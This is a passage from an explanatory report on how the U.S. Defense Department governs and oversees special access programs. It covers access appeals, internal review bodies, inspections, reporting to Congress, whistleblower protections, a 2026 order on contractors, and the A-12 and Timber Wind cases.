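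A program security officer, after consulting the access approval authority, may suspend access at once. The person must then receive written notice that briefly states the reasons, as far as national security allows, and may respond with relevant facts. The SAP office of the service or agency decides whether to continue the suspension or revoke access.

Most of the deadlines apply to security incidents. If Eze leaves a decoy drawing in an unapproved room, staff must give notice within 24 hours of discovering it, and an initial report is due within 10 business days of that notice. The SAP office then has seven business days to choose an interim response. It may take no action, require a step such as retraining, temporarily bar Eze from additional programs, or suspend Eze's existing access.

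A final report is due within 30 business days of the notification, unless the office grants an extension, and the office has 14 more business days to choose one of four outcomes:

- **Reinstate.** Eze regains full eligibility.
- **Suspend.** Eze remains out temporarily.
- **Debrief for cause.** Eze loses current access and becomes ineligible for any SAP.
- **Revoke.** Eze becomes permanently ineligible.

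The whole process should therefore take about nine weeks. But the manual's list of outcomes sets no maximum length for a final suspension and doesn't specify whether or when someone debriefed for cause can return.

Officials must report a suspension to the clearance adjudicators on the same calendar day, and the Department of Defense directive requires the SAP Central Office to tell every SAP director about suspensions, revocations and reinstatements. Losing access to one program can therefore affect a person's standing in all the others.

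### Reconsideration and the end of Air Force hearings

Military, civilian and contractor staff who lose access may ask for reconsideration. The manual entitles them to a written explanation, the documents behind the decision as far as the Freedom of Information Act and the Privacy Act would allow, and a chance to reply in writing. They may also seek review by the cognizant authority or a designee.

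The cognizant authority can deny any of this by personally certifying that providing it would cause extraordinary damage to national security, and nobody can challenge that certification. The manual also creates no right to go to court. A first-time candidate such as Eze probably can't use the process, since the manual offers it to people who "have access to DoD SAPs". But one clause refers to documents behind a "denial", so one could argue that the process covers first-time candidates too.

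The manual doesn't promise a hearing, but the Air Force used to offer one. The law firm Tully Rinckey describes a board of three people who decided appeals by majority vote. Appellants had 30 days to request a review, and could submit only a written case or also appear in person with a lawyer. The firm thought appearing was almost always worth the expense. It also warned that appellants didn't necessarily receive a statement of reasons and might "have just done poorly on a polygraph". A decision made on that basis would be hard to reconcile with the polygraph limits in the department's own manual.

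A memo of January 21, 2026 ended in-person and virtual hearings for Air Force SAP appeals, according to Federal News Network's *Air Force ends hearings for SAP appeals, raising due process questions* (2026). The deputy director of the Air Force's SAP office now reviews the documents and decides whether restoring access would pose a security risk. The appellant can appeal that decision to the director of the same office, whose ruling is final.

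Dan Meyer, a partner at Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that the new process's effect depends on whether appellants can see the damaging information and answer it in writing. If they can, he thought the process might be an acceptable substitute. If officials rely only on existing security files, he said, it would be a loss of due process. Meyer represents appellants and has an interest in hearings, but his distinction is fair, because a written reply is of little use to someone who doesn't know the accusation.

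The department's manual largely answers Meyer's question, at least on paper. It binds the Air Force, and it requires an explanation, the releasable documents and a written reply unless the cognizant authority makes the national security certification. The manual also allows an appeal above the SAP office to the cognizant authority, which is hard to reconcile with making the director's ruling final. Both rules can hold only if the director is acting as that authority's designee, in which case the office would be reviewing its own decision.

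The article gives no Air Force explanation for the change. Meyer suggested that the service might want to tighten security or might find hearings too hard to staff, and that the Pentagon could be rewriting its SAP rules more broadly. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries dated as late as July 10, 2026, still lists the January 2025 manual without amendment. On January 30, Tully Rinckey was still advising clients that it was unclear whether they could learn the reasons for a decision or respond to them.

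In ordinary clearance cases, by contrast, a 2026 memo from the Pentagon's general counsel ordered the department's clearance agency to stop holding its own appeal hearings and voided the decisions based on them, ClearanceJobs reported. The cases went to a separate body, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. According to its *Personal Appearance Program*, its administrative judges hear military and civilian staff in person and send a written recommendation to an appeals board. An Air Force officer who loses a clearance can therefore appear before a judge from outside the agency that built the case, while one who loses only SAP access has to rely on the file.

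## Who inside the executive branch checks these programs?

Most of the people who check the Pentagon's SAPs work for the Pentagon, and some work for the official whose program they check. The Department of Defense's September 2024 directive sets up three governing bodies and names five oversight authorities, and the January 2025 manual adds inspections. The Department of War's index, *DoW Directives*, has entries dated as late as June 2026 and lists no change to the directive.

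### The three governing bodies

The SAP Senior Working Group handles most of the business, and every voting member runs a SAP office. The director of the SAP Central Office chairs the group. The other voters are the directors of nine SAP offices, which serve the under secretaries for research, acquisition, policy and intelligence, the three military departments, the special operations staff and the Joint Staff. The comptroller, the general counsel, the cost assessment director and the chief information officer send representatives who can argue but cannot vote.

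Besides the changes to the tree described earlier, the group reviews emerging technologies that might need protection and periodically examines how SAPs are run. It can also ask a service to request inclusion for a capability that looks ready to share with military commands, which gives it some power over a service that is withholding a useful weapon.

The Senior Review Group, the next level up, mainly settles disagreements from the working group and reviews papers on their way to the top committee. Each member of that committee names a representative to the group in writing. The group has no chair, and its members use the authority of their own posts, so a dispute they can't settle will probably go higher.

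The deputy secretary of defense chairs the Special Access Program Oversight Committee and calls its meetings. Its 20 members include five under secretaries, the general counsel, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and senior leaders of each military service, but not the inspector general. The committee takes up issues that the review group refers to it, considers whether SAPs meet the needs of military commands, and conducts the annual review.

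Suppose the Navy wants a new sub-compartment for its decoy, and the Air Force thinks the secret belongs in an existing program. If the working group can't agree, the question goes to the review group and then, if necessary, to the committee, under the Department of Defense instruction. Once the governing bodies settle on a recommendation, the Central Office director forwards it to the deputy secretary with "any alternative views of dissenting members". The working group receives a copy of the deputy secretary's decision.

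This record of dissent covers only recommendations that reach the deputy secretary. The director can approve many lower-tier changes with the working group's "concurrence", but neither the directive nor the instruction specifies whether that requires a majority or unanimity. Because disagreements are supposed to be escalated, one objection should be enough to send a case to a higher level. But no rule requires the director to record objections to a change approved at the lower level.

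All three bodies are advisory. The deputy secretary chairs the top one and also receives its advice. The Central Office director, who schedules the reviews, reports to the deputy secretary too. This arrangement is well suited to stopping one service from acting alone but does much less to restrain the department's own leadership.

### The cognizant authority and the oversight authority

Every SAP has a cognizant authority, who uses and manages its protection, and an oversight authority, who supervises it. The cognizant authority proposes changes to the program, controls the budget for the capability, arranges counterintelligence support, and appoints the officials who approve its rooms and computers. The oversight authority makes sure the work stays within the approved scope and doesn't duplicate another SAP. The five oversight authorities are the under secretaries for research, acquisition,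 policy and intelligence, and the director of the Central Office.

In the fictional QUIET HARBOR umbrella, the secretary of the Navy might be the cognizant authority for the jammer, and the under secretary for acquisition might be its oversight authority. If Navy engineers began hiding an unrelated satellite project in the jammer's sub-compartment, the under secretary would be responsible for catching it. The separation is real because the under secretary doesn't work for the Navy, although both officials answer to the secretary of defense.

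The separation can disappear, because the four under secretaries may be cognizant authorities too. The instruction allows one official to hold both roles for the same SAP, on the condition that this official coordinates its oversight with all the other oversight authorities. The directive itself creates the overlap in two situations:

- When a foreign government shares a capability with the Pentagon, the Central Office director holds both roles for the SAP that protects it.
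- When a part of the Pentagon outside the intelligence community shares a compartmented intelligence capability, the under secretary for intelligence and security holds both.

There may be practical reasons for this, such as letting an ally deal with a single office and limiting how many people know the secret. But coordinating with the other four officials is a weak substitute for a second overseer. They can object, but the rule does not require their agreement or give any of them the final decision. They also have their own programs and may later want the same leniency from a colleague. The department could have made one of the four the oversight authority in each such case.

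### The annual review

In the yearly review, the organizations using a SAP first confirm that they still need it. The oversight authority then reviews the program and sends a recommendation to the Senior Review Group, and the oversight committee makes the decision. The committee also considers whether each waived program still needs its waiver.

The first step is the least independent, because the people who use a protection consider whether they should keep it. They know the secret best, but they would also bear the inconvenience and risk of giving the protection up. People with less at stake join in the later steps, but they depend heavily on what the users tell them.

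The instruction also sets no consequence for a late or cursory review. An established SAP continues regardless, because the 210-day limit applies only to proposals and the instruction has no automatic expiry like the one in President Carter's order. Because the department does not disclose the number of SAPs, outsiders cannot work out how much attention 20 busy officials can give each one.

### The register

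The central register of who has SAP access also covers every room approved for SAP work. The Department of Defense manual calls the current system the Joint Access Database Environment. SAP offices must process access requests and room approvals in it so that staff across the system can see them. The Central Office director reports to the oversight committee each year on approved facilities, sorted by installation, contractor location and international connection.

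The register lets a security officer look up a visitor's approvals and lets an inspector compare the people working in a room with the people allowed to be there. It shows what people are permitted to see but doesn't record what they have read. Separate accountability officers track Top Secret SAP documents and equipment. They track Secret material only if the cognizant authority's SAP office tells them to.

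### Inspections

The manual exempts no organization from inspection. The local security officer inspects each facility at least once a year and sends the results to the program's security staff within 30 days. Outside inspectors come at least every two years. They check security management, personnel vetting, accountability for documents and equipment, physical security, cybersecurity and security training, along with any topics the Central Office has chosen for special emphasis.

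The cognizant authority's SAP office can decide to make an inspection unannounced. A subcontractor may still get some warning, because the lead contractor must have a security representative present and presumably has to know when to send one.

The manual provides four ratings:

| Rating | What inspectors found | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Commendable | No deficiencies | No corrective action |
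| Satisfactory | Effective security and no serious problems | Another inspection within 24 months |
| Marginal | Problems that could expose secrets if nobody fixes them | Re-inspection of the weak areas within 90 days |
| Unsatisfactory | Problems that have exposed secrets or probably will | Immediate shutdown of the affected area of work until staff fix the problem |

A shutdown is a serious penalty, and the manual forbids staff to relabel a bad inspection as an "assistance visit" to keep the findings off the record. But the inspectors have limited independence. The cognizant authority's SAP office appoints both them and the program's own security manager or security officer, who determines the rating in most cases. That person may be grading security arrangements they helped to set up. A facility that wants to keep working after an unsatisfactory rating applies to the same office.

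Contractors will soon lose an inspector from outside this chain. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the department's clearance agency, still oversees security on some SAP contracts. By July 31, 2029, that work must pass to the cognizant authorities, who have to use a different security office. These offices must meet the federal standards for contractor security, including those on how often to inspect. The new inspectors will know the programs better than the agency did, but they will answer to the officials who run them.

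### Lawyers, testers and auditors

The directive requires the department's general counsel to review plans for new SAPs, but not plans that add a secret to an existing SAP, which is the more common route. The general counsel's representative on the working group can still raise a legal objection. The responsible organization's own lawyers provide the legal review that accompanies a request for apportionment. They are bound by the law like any other lawyers, but their client is the organization that wants the weapon approved.

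Other officials check whether the programs are worth the money. The cost assessment director gives the secretary independent estimates. The director of operational test and evaluation, who checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, works with the SAP offices for acquisition and research to select acquisition SAPs for oversight. The testing office has less capacity than it used to. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the department defended cuts there as saving money, while critics warned of costly mistakes.

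The directive also makes the assistant to the secretary for privacy, civil liberties and transparency responsible for audits under the department's intelligence oversight rules. The assistant has no separate SAP office and relies for SAP administration on the under secretary for intelligence and security, one of the officials whose programs the assistant may need to audit.

### Reporting fraud and waste

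Anyone who suspects fraud, waste, abuse or corruption in a SAP is not allowed to report it through the ordinary channels, because the report itself could reveal secret information. They must use the contacts provided by the security director of the cognizant authority's SAP office, and every SAP facility must display these contacts prominently. They can make a report without consulting a manager or getting a manager's permission.

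That last rule protects an engineer who complains about the manager, but offers less protection to one who complains about the SAP office, which chose the contacts. The manual's fraud provisions don't require a contact outside that office, and they don't guarantee confidentiality or protection from retaliation. A separate directive protects military whistleblowers.

### The Inspector General

The inspector general is the most independent official in the department who can examine a SAP. The president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 gives the office broad access to the department's records. But the secretary of defense can stop an audit or investigation that involves sensitive operational plans, intelligence or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general must then inform congressional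 committees within 30 days, so the secretary can't block an inquiry without Congress learning of it. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Donald Trump did with Robert Storch in January 2025.

The SAP directive and instruction apply to the inspector general's office but give it no duties and no special way to get access to a program. Its staff apparently must be nominated and approved like everyone else, which gives the people they are examining a chance to delay them.

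The public can learn very little from some of these inquiries. On December 11, 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General posted little more than the title and report number of its *Management Advisory* (2025). According to the full title, the Senate Armed Services Committee ordered the evaluation in "Enclosure 11" of a classified annex to the 2025 defense authorization act. The office released no redacted version. Eight days earlier, it had published its *Evaluation of a Classified program FY 24-1* (2025) in the same way. Neither notice identifies the program, indicates whether it is a SAP, or discloses what the inspectors found.

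The office has sometimes released more. In April 2019 John Greenewald, who runs a website of released government records, filed a public records request for a classified evaluation of SAP inspections at contractors. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2019) replied that August with a redacted report. According to The Black Vault's *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program*, the evaluation was meant to determine whether inspections by the services and agencies effectively protected contractors' facilities, information and technology. That question will matter more after 2029, when the services and agencies take over the remaining contractor oversight.

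### The Information Security Oversight Office

The Information Security Oversight Office is part of the National Archives, so its director does not work for the secretary of defense. The White House order entitles the director to access to SAPs to check that agencies follow the classification rules, subject to each program's security requirements. An agency head may limit this access to the director and one other employee of the office, or to the director alone if a program is extraordinarily sensitive and vulnerable.

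The director can require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order. The agency may appeal to the president, and the information stays classified until the appeal is decided. Most overseers have less power than this, but one or two people can examine only a small part of a large program. They also deal with the Pentagon mainly through the under secretary for intelligence and security, who oversees SAPs and may run some.

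The order requires an agency head, when asked, to brief the White House national security adviser, or someone the adviser designates, on any or all of the agency's SAPs.

### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, is outside the executive branch, but the Pentagon controls its access to SAPs. Under the instruction, the deputy secretary or the Central Office director may grant eligible GAO staff access for specific projects. The director must first consult the chairs and ranking members of the defense committees, unless legislation has already assigned the GAO a task involving SAPs.

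GAO auditors don't depend on the secretary of defense for their jobs, which makes them more independent than anyone in the department. But they need the Pentagon's approval for each project, and the instruction says officials "may" grant it but doesn't require them to. When a law assigns the GAO a task, there is no need to consult the committees, but the instruction still doesn't make approval automatic.

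## What must Congress be told, and what can be withheld from it?

GAO auditors need the Pentagon's approval to enter a SAP, but section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of defense to tell Congress's defense committees about the programs. The section defines these committees as the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber and the defense subcommittee of each Appropriations committee.

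### Reports and notices

By March 1 each year, the secretary must report the total amount that the president's budget requests for SAPs. For each program in the budget, the report must include a brief description, the main milestones, the actual cost in every past year, the estimated total cost, and the estimated cost for the current year, the budget year and each of the four years after that. A committee can use these figures to spot a program that keeps getting more expensive, but the secretary decides how much the "brief" description reveals.

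In another report, due February 1, the secretary must give notice of each new program, justify making it a SAP and estimate its total cost. The secretary must also identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission, which helps the committees avoid paying for the same thing twice.

The secretary must also tell the committees at least 14 days before changing a SAP's classification or making its secrets public, and must give the reasons and any plans for an announcement. In exceptional circumstances the secretary may give less notice, but must still give it before the change and explain the delay. The 1987 law let the Pentagon report a change in a program's SAP status up to 30 days after it took effect, but Congress amended the law in 1990 to require advance notice. The secretary must also promptly explain any change in the criteria for designating SAPs.

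The two yearly reports may no longer be mandatory. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the defense authorization act for 2017 ended the requirement effective December 31, 2021. The note was still in the official text issued in August 2025. The note does not affect the event-based notices or the 30-day wait described below.

The Pentagon still seems to expect to report to Congress. The Department of Defense instruction of September 2024 assigns officials to contribute to the SAP reports and commits the department to giving the committees any further budget material they request within their jurisdiction. The committees also control the department's funding, so a secretary who refused to report would be taking a risk. But the department could abandon this practice more easily than it could a legal duty.

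### What a waiver removes

The law requires the secretary to tell a small group of members of Congress even about waived programs, which people often claim are hidden from Congress altogether. Under section 119(e), the secretary may leave particular information out of a report or a classification notice after determining, case by case, that including it would adversely affect national security. The secretary must then give the omitted information, and the justification for omitting it, jointly to the chair and the ranking minority member of each defense committee. That is 12 people, or fewer if someone holds two of the posts. Because the disclosure is joint, the secretary can't tell only members of the president's party.

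The statute allows the secretary to waive the reporting requirement only for individual items of information, so a report could in principle give a program's cost and omit its description. The Pentagon's rules instead treat the waiver as a status that a whole program either has or lacks.

The instruction allows wider access than the statute in one respect, because it also opens waived programs to each committee's staff directors and one security manager. It gives the intelligence committees the same access to programs in their jurisdiction. Only the staff directors receive budget justifications for waived programs. Anyone else in Congress needs the approval of the secretary or deputy secretary.

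Suppose the jammer in the fictional QUIET HARBOR umbrella is a waived program that costs $60 million a year. An ordinary member of the House Armed Services Committee could learn about the decoy but not the jammer. The chair and the ranking member would receive the jammer's costs and milestones, and the secretary's reasons for withholding them from everyone else.

The arrangement still leaves Congress in a weak position. Most members may vote on a budget that includes the jammer without knowing it exists. A chair with doubts about the jammer has few people to consult and no power to give another member access. Section 119 also sets no deadline for telling the leaders. If the yearly reports have lapsed, then on a strict reading the secretary no longer has a yearly report to waive, and so has no duty to give the leaders a substitute.

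### When the 30-day wait applies

Under Section 119(f), a SAP "may not be initiated until" the defense committees have received notice of it and 30 days have passed. Congress added this wait in 1990, and it took effect in October 1991. It gives the committees a month to ask questions or threaten the program's funding, though they cannot veto the program. The secretary's waiver power does not cover this clause, so even a waived program should have to wait. The notice for such a program presumably goes to the few people allowed to know about it.

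The Pentagon's instruction applies the 30-day wait more narrowly than the statute's wording suggests. The statute covers any "special access program", and the Pentagon counts each tier of its hierarchy as such a program, but the instruction mentions the wait only for new umbrellas.

There is a good textual argument that the wait also applies to new compartments and sub-compartments. The instruction's glossary defines establishment, which includes adding either one, as "initiation of SAP protections", and the statute also uses the word "initiated". In addition, a department can't narrow a law by issuing an instruction.

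The Pentagon could answer that Congress wrote the clause decades before the current tree existed, and that section 119 never defines a SAP. The reporting clauses describe something with a budget, milestones and yearly costs, which many sub-compartments may not have. The White House order on classification also supports a narrower reading, in which not every compartment is a SAP. The order allows only a few officials to create SAPs, and the director of the SAP Central Office, who may create most compartments, is not one of them. If each compartment were legally a SAP, the director would apparently need the president's authorization to create it. The department may therefore be using the term more broadly in its own rules than the law does.

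The statute's wording seems to support the committees when a new compartment protects a weapon with its own budget. It supports them less when a sub-compartment only separates one engineering detail from another. The difference matters because new umbrellas are expected to be rare under the instruction, so the wait as the Pentagon states it will seldom apply.

The committees should still hear about changes lower in the hierarchy. The instruction requires the Central Office to notify them of changes to the secrets that SAPs protect, but the notice comes after the decision and there is no waiting period. Because this requirement appears in a paragraph about the deputy secretary's decisions, it is also unclear whether it covers compartments that the director approves alone.

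### Who on Capitol Hill may be read in

The SAP Central Office prepares the access requests for members of Congress and their staff. The Department of Defense instruction sets different limits for different people:

| Person | Access allowed |
|---|---|
| Chair and ranking member of a defense or intelligence committee | SAPs in the committee's jurisdiction, including waived ones |
| Other members of those committees | SAPs in the committee's jurisdiction, except waived ones |
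| Each committee's staff directors and one security manager | Waived SAPs in the committee's jurisdiction |
| One professional staff member for each party on each committee | Non-waived SAPs in the committee's jurisdiction, on request |
| One staff member for each party leader in the House and Senate | "All DoD SAPs" |
| Other members of Congress and other professional staff | Non-waived SAPs, case by case |
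| Members' personal staff | None |

The intelligence committees may access only the SAPs that the secretary or deputy secretary of defense designates as intelligence or intelligence-related, so the Pentagon has a good deal of control over what those committees can see.

When a member from outside these committees asks for access, the Central Office director consults the chairs and ranking members of the defense committees in that member's chamber. If any of them objects, the secretary or deputy secretary decides, so a committee leader can delay a colleague's access but can't veto it.

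Members and staff inherit access in the usual way, except to waived sub-compartments. Congressional access is therefore broad, but few staff support it. One professional staff member may have to follow every SAP in a committee's jurisdiction for a whole party, and a member can't ask an aide from their own office to help read the material.

The instruction's rules for leadership staff are contradictory. One paragraph lets the Speaker, the House minority leader and the two Senate leaders each nominate an aide for access to all of the Pentagon's SAPs. Another limits access to waived programs to committee leaders and a few committee staff, unless the secretary or deputy secretary approves more people. The instruction has no separate paragraph on the four leaders' own access.

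Read literally, it also requires members of Congress to meet the ordinary conditions for access, including holding a clearance and being subject to random polygraphs. Members don't normally go through clearance investigations, because their election entitles them to see classified information, so the department presumably doesn't apply those conditions to them in full.

### Nuclear and civilian programs

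Other agencies' SAPs come under separate laws, which copy much of section 119 but change how a waiver works.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, reports to the defense committees under section 2426 of title 50. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* says that the agency's administrator, unlike the secretary of defense, may also waive the notice and 30-day wait if they would harm national security. The administrator must still give the committees' leaders the information and the reasons, but a nuclear program can begin before the committees have had a month to respond.

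Most civilian departments have a much weaker waiver under section 3348 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, which covers agencies outside the Pentagon, the nuclear agency and the intelligence community. These agencies report to congressional leadership, the committees that authorize and fund them, and the main oversight committee in each chamber. If a department head waives part of a report, the omitted information still goes to the same recipients, along with the justification for omitting it.

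| Agency running the program | Who receives waived information | Can the agency skip the 30-day wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (section 119) | Chair and ranking member of each defense committee | No |
| Nuclear agency (section 2426) | The same leaders | Yes, if complying would adversely affect national security |
| Other covered departments (section 3348) | All the committees and leaders entitled to the report | No |

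Unlike section 119, section 3348 also defines a SAP. It must be established by a department head with authority to classify information, and it must impose need-to-know or access controls beyond those normally required. A Pentagon compartment imposes such controls, but a department head may not have established it. The definition therefore would not settle the argument over the 30-day wait, even if it applied to the Pentagon.

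The next section of the code, 3348a, deals with sensitive programs that other laws don't cover. Agencies must report these to congressional leadership.

### Controls that resemble SAPs

The Pentagon can also restrict a secret to a list of approved people without making it a SAP. It calls these arrangements alternative compensatory control measures. If Congress had regulated only SAPs, officials could have avoided its reporting rules by choosing the other label.

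Section 119a of title 10 closes most of that gap. According to PolicyRisk's *Programs Managed Under Alternative Compensatory Control Measures*, which reproduces the law, the secretary must provide the same yearly information, 14-day notice of classification changes and substitute disclosure to committee leaders. The 30-day wait also applies, but the secretary may start a program early if waiting would cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. In that case, the secretary must notify the committees and justify the decision within 10 days.

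In December 2021, Congress also added a provision to Section 119a that bars the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from reducing the defense committees' access to classified programs, including SAPs. It covers any program the committees could already see on that date and later programs within their jurisdiction.

This guarantee is hard to reconcile with waivers. Read literally, it would stop the secretary from giving waived status to a SAP that the full committees could see in 2021, and perhaps from waiving any new one. But Congress left the waiver powers in place, in section 119 and section 119a itself, so it probably did not intend to abolish them. The literal reading is most convincing for older programs, because waiving them would take away access that the committees already had.

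### Employees who want to tell Congress something

Under the Department of Defense instruction, a Pentagon employee who intends to brief Congress or give it SAP material must notify and coordinate with the SAP Central Office and the oversight authority's SAP office, even if the member being briefed has access to the program. The employee does this through the SAP office of the service or agency that manages the program. Official answers to congressional questions also go through the Central Office director.

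The rule helps the department keep secrets from people without access and avoid contradictory briefings. But an engineer who thinks a program's managers are misleading Congress must first warn the managers' own SAP office. The instruction requires employees to "coordinate" but doesn't specify whether an office may refuse.

Other laws protect people who report wrongdoing to Congress, with different rules for different employers:

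- Section 7211 of title 5 forbids interference with federal employees' right to give Congress information. Section 2302 of the same title protects civilian employees from reprisals for some classified disclosures to Congress. An agency outside the intelligence community must have classified the information, and it must not reveal intelligence sources or methods.
- Section 1034 of title 10 prevents anyone from restricting a service member's lawful communications with a member of Congress or an inspector general.
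- Section 4701 of title 10 forbids defense contractors to punish employees for reporting matters such as gross waste or lawbreaking to Congress. It excludes work for the intelligence agencies, and it does not itself authorize anyone to disclose classified information.
- Employees and contractors of the Pentagon's main intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to the department's inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. The agency head then has seven days to forward a credible complaint to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects or distorts the complaint, the employee may contact those committees directly, after giving notice and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

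Contractors in intelligence work have another safeguard in section 3347 of the U.S. Code, which requires each of their secrecy agreements to state that it does not bar disclosures to Congress. The section covers people connected with "an intelligence or intelligence-related activity" who are not government employees, so it may not protect an engineer on an ordinary weapons program.

A law against reprisals doesn't give a member of Congress access to a SAP. Suppose Eze, the fictional contractor working on the decoy, discovers that someone falsified its test results. Eze can safely give the details only to someone who is read in, such as a member of an Armed Services Committee or one of its approved staff. If the decoy is a waived program, Eze can safely tell only a few committee leaders and their senior staff. If the program is unacknowledged, even asking a member's office for help could be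 risky, because Eze might reveal that the program exists.

The inspector general is probably the easier place to start, although investigators may need to be read in as well.

### The November 2026 order on contractors

The White House took more control over contacts with Congress in November 2026, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and began preparing investigations for January. In a memo that emerged on November 16, White House counsel Will Scharf required agencies to get White House permission before their employees testify.

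President Trump then signed an executive order on contractors on November 20, published by the White House as *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). According to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026), all federal contractors and subcontractors must immediately notify the White House and their contracting agency of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the administration considers protected by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some internal communications confidential. About 100,000 companies hold federal contracts, not counting subcontractors.

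A company that disobeys the order could lose its contracts or be barred from future ones. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) explains that these penalties are not automatic, because the order directs agencies to consider which enforcement measures are appropriate. Agencies must also hold contractors responsible for their subcontractors' compliance, according to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026). The president's budget office is to write detailed guidance.

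The administration's case rests partly on confidentiality. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that agencies would hesitate to share sensitive information with contractors who might pass it to Congress, and that this would "deadlock critical government programs." The order says Congress may seek executive branch information only for a valid legislative purpose that does not intrude on core executive functions. It also accuses some congressional leaders of "harassing private companies."

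Its other argument is that contractors and agencies waste money when they respond to the same requests with separate legal strategies. This claim supports the order's legal basis, the federal procurement statute, which lets presidents set policies for economical and efficient contracting. Several federal courts refused to let President Biden use the same statute to require vaccination among contractors' staff, so this order may also face a challenge.

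Critics say the order puts companies in an impossible position. *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* (Tillipman, 2026) describes a choice between "an existential risk to their business today and contempt proceedings tomorrow." *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order* (Ahdout, 2026) warns that contractors might risk contempt of Congress. *Trump Is Demanding Private Federal Contractors Obtain His Prior Permission* (Executive Watch, 2026) calls the order an attempt to undermine investigations of corruption. Executive Watch openly opposes the president, but the timing makes its suspicion reasonable.

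The confidentiality argument is weaker for SAPs than for ordinary contracts. Contractors already have to keep SAP information from anyone without access, including most of Congress, so the order can add little protection against leaks. But it can stop committee members and staff who do have access from checking the Pentagon's account against the company's. If an approved staff member asked Eze's employer for the decoy's original test data, the company would have to alert the White House. It might then be told to withhold its communications with the Navy, since executive privilege can apply even when the person asking has a clearance.

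The company would also need a secure way to send the alert, since a request about an unacknowledged program could reveal a secret to White House lawyers who haven't been given access to it.

The order does not change what the secretary must report under section 119, because a president can't repeal a statute. Its effect on whistleblowers is less certain. The notification rule applies to congressional requests, so it doesn't seem to cover an employee who approaches a committee unprompted. If the committee then sends the company questions about the complaint, the rule applies, and the White House learns that an employee may have talked to the committee.

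## Where has oversight of secret programs failed, and where has it worked?

Most evidence about how well overseers control secret programs is secret. A few cases have left a detailed public record, usually because Congress demanded an inquiry or somebody leaked. Most of these cases involve Pentagon SAPs. One exception is the surveillance program that President George W. Bush started after September 11, 2001, though officials read people into it in much the same way.

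### The A-12's billion-dollar overrun

The A-12 Avenger II was meant to be a stealth bomber for the Navy's aircraft carriers. In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it. The contract called for a first flight in June 1990 and set a ceiling price of $4.777 billion, above which the companies would bear the costs. The program was a SAP from the beginning, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991).

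Special access status kept the A-12's cost data from an office whose job was to spot overruns. Wayne Abba, then the Pentagon's senior analyst for contract performance, recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that the office routinely reviewed cost data from large contracts and often found trouble before the military services reported it.

In December 1989 Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, ordered a review of four aircraft programs. On March 26, 1990, a senior acquisition official got Abba's office access to the A-12 program. An analyst who gained access that day promptly reported that the contract was a disaster. The head of the office, Gary Christle, checked the data and concluded that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. The inspector general dates this analysis to March 28, about two days after the office gained access, and says it also found the program at least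 a year behind schedule.

John Betti, the under secretary for acquisition, heard the estimate on April 4 and later asked the two companies about it. General Dynamics told him the overrun might be $100 million to $300 million, and McDonnell Douglas expected none. Betti thought Christle was very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and did not present the estimate to Cheney as a serious warning.

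According to GAO, Cheney told Congress on April 26 that the aircraft would fly by early 1991 and that development would stay within the ceiling. On May 31 the Navy ordered six more aircraft for over $1.1 billion. The next day the companies admitted that the first flight would be late, that they could not absorb the overrun, and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications.

Because the office got access late, it lost months in which it could have warned of trouble, and its inexperience with the program gave Betti a reason to discount the warning when it came.

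But secrecy was probably not the main cause, because people inside the program already knew about the problems. In July 1989 a Navy cost analyst noted in a footnote that, by one method of calculation, the contract was about $200 million over its ceiling. The Pentagon comptroller's staff raised overruns and delays in a draft budget paper that August.

The Navy's inquiry, led by the senior Navy lawyer Chester Paul Beach, concluded in November 1990 that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if people had used them properly. Government auditors at both companies' plants had skipped essential checks, and later audits found overpayments of about $227 million. Abba adds that one admiral suppressed unfavorable cost figures so they would not distract a senior official from approving the next stage. Abba is hardly neutral, since Christle, a close colleague, served on Beach's team,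 but the inspector general gives the same account of the main events.

Congress also had some information about the program. The Congressional Research Service (1989) noted that lawmakers had already required regular cost reports on the aircraft, then known as the Advanced Tactical Aircraft. Those reports did not help much while the Navy itself was projecting costs below the ceiling.

The Navy secretary censured and reassigned two officers and asked a third to retire early. Betti resigned in December, after the inspector general faulted him for accepting general assurances. The Navy ended the contract on January 7, 1991, before any A-12 had flown. By then the Pentagon had spent about $3 billion, according to GAO's *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* (1991).

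The Navy's inquiry also recommended fixing any gaps in oversight that security rules had caused. Progress was slow, and the Department of Defense Inspector General (2017) was still telling the Pentagon's contract audit agency to set up a formal process for requesting access to classified programs.

### Timber Wind and the case for special protection

Timber Wind's secrecy may never have met the Pentagon's own test. In 1987 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon's missile defense agency, began the project to develop a nuclear-powered rocket that would intercept enemy missiles, and budgeted about $139 million for it over five years. The rules required a written explanation of why normal security would not be enough, much as they do today. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The TIMBER WIND Special Access Program* (1992) found the explanation inadequate.

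The agency had given three reasons for wanting a SAP:

- **To hide the link between the rocket technology and missile defense.** The auditors answered that the agency's mission was public and that unclassified studies had discussed the technology since the 1950s. One had even considered its use in missile defense.
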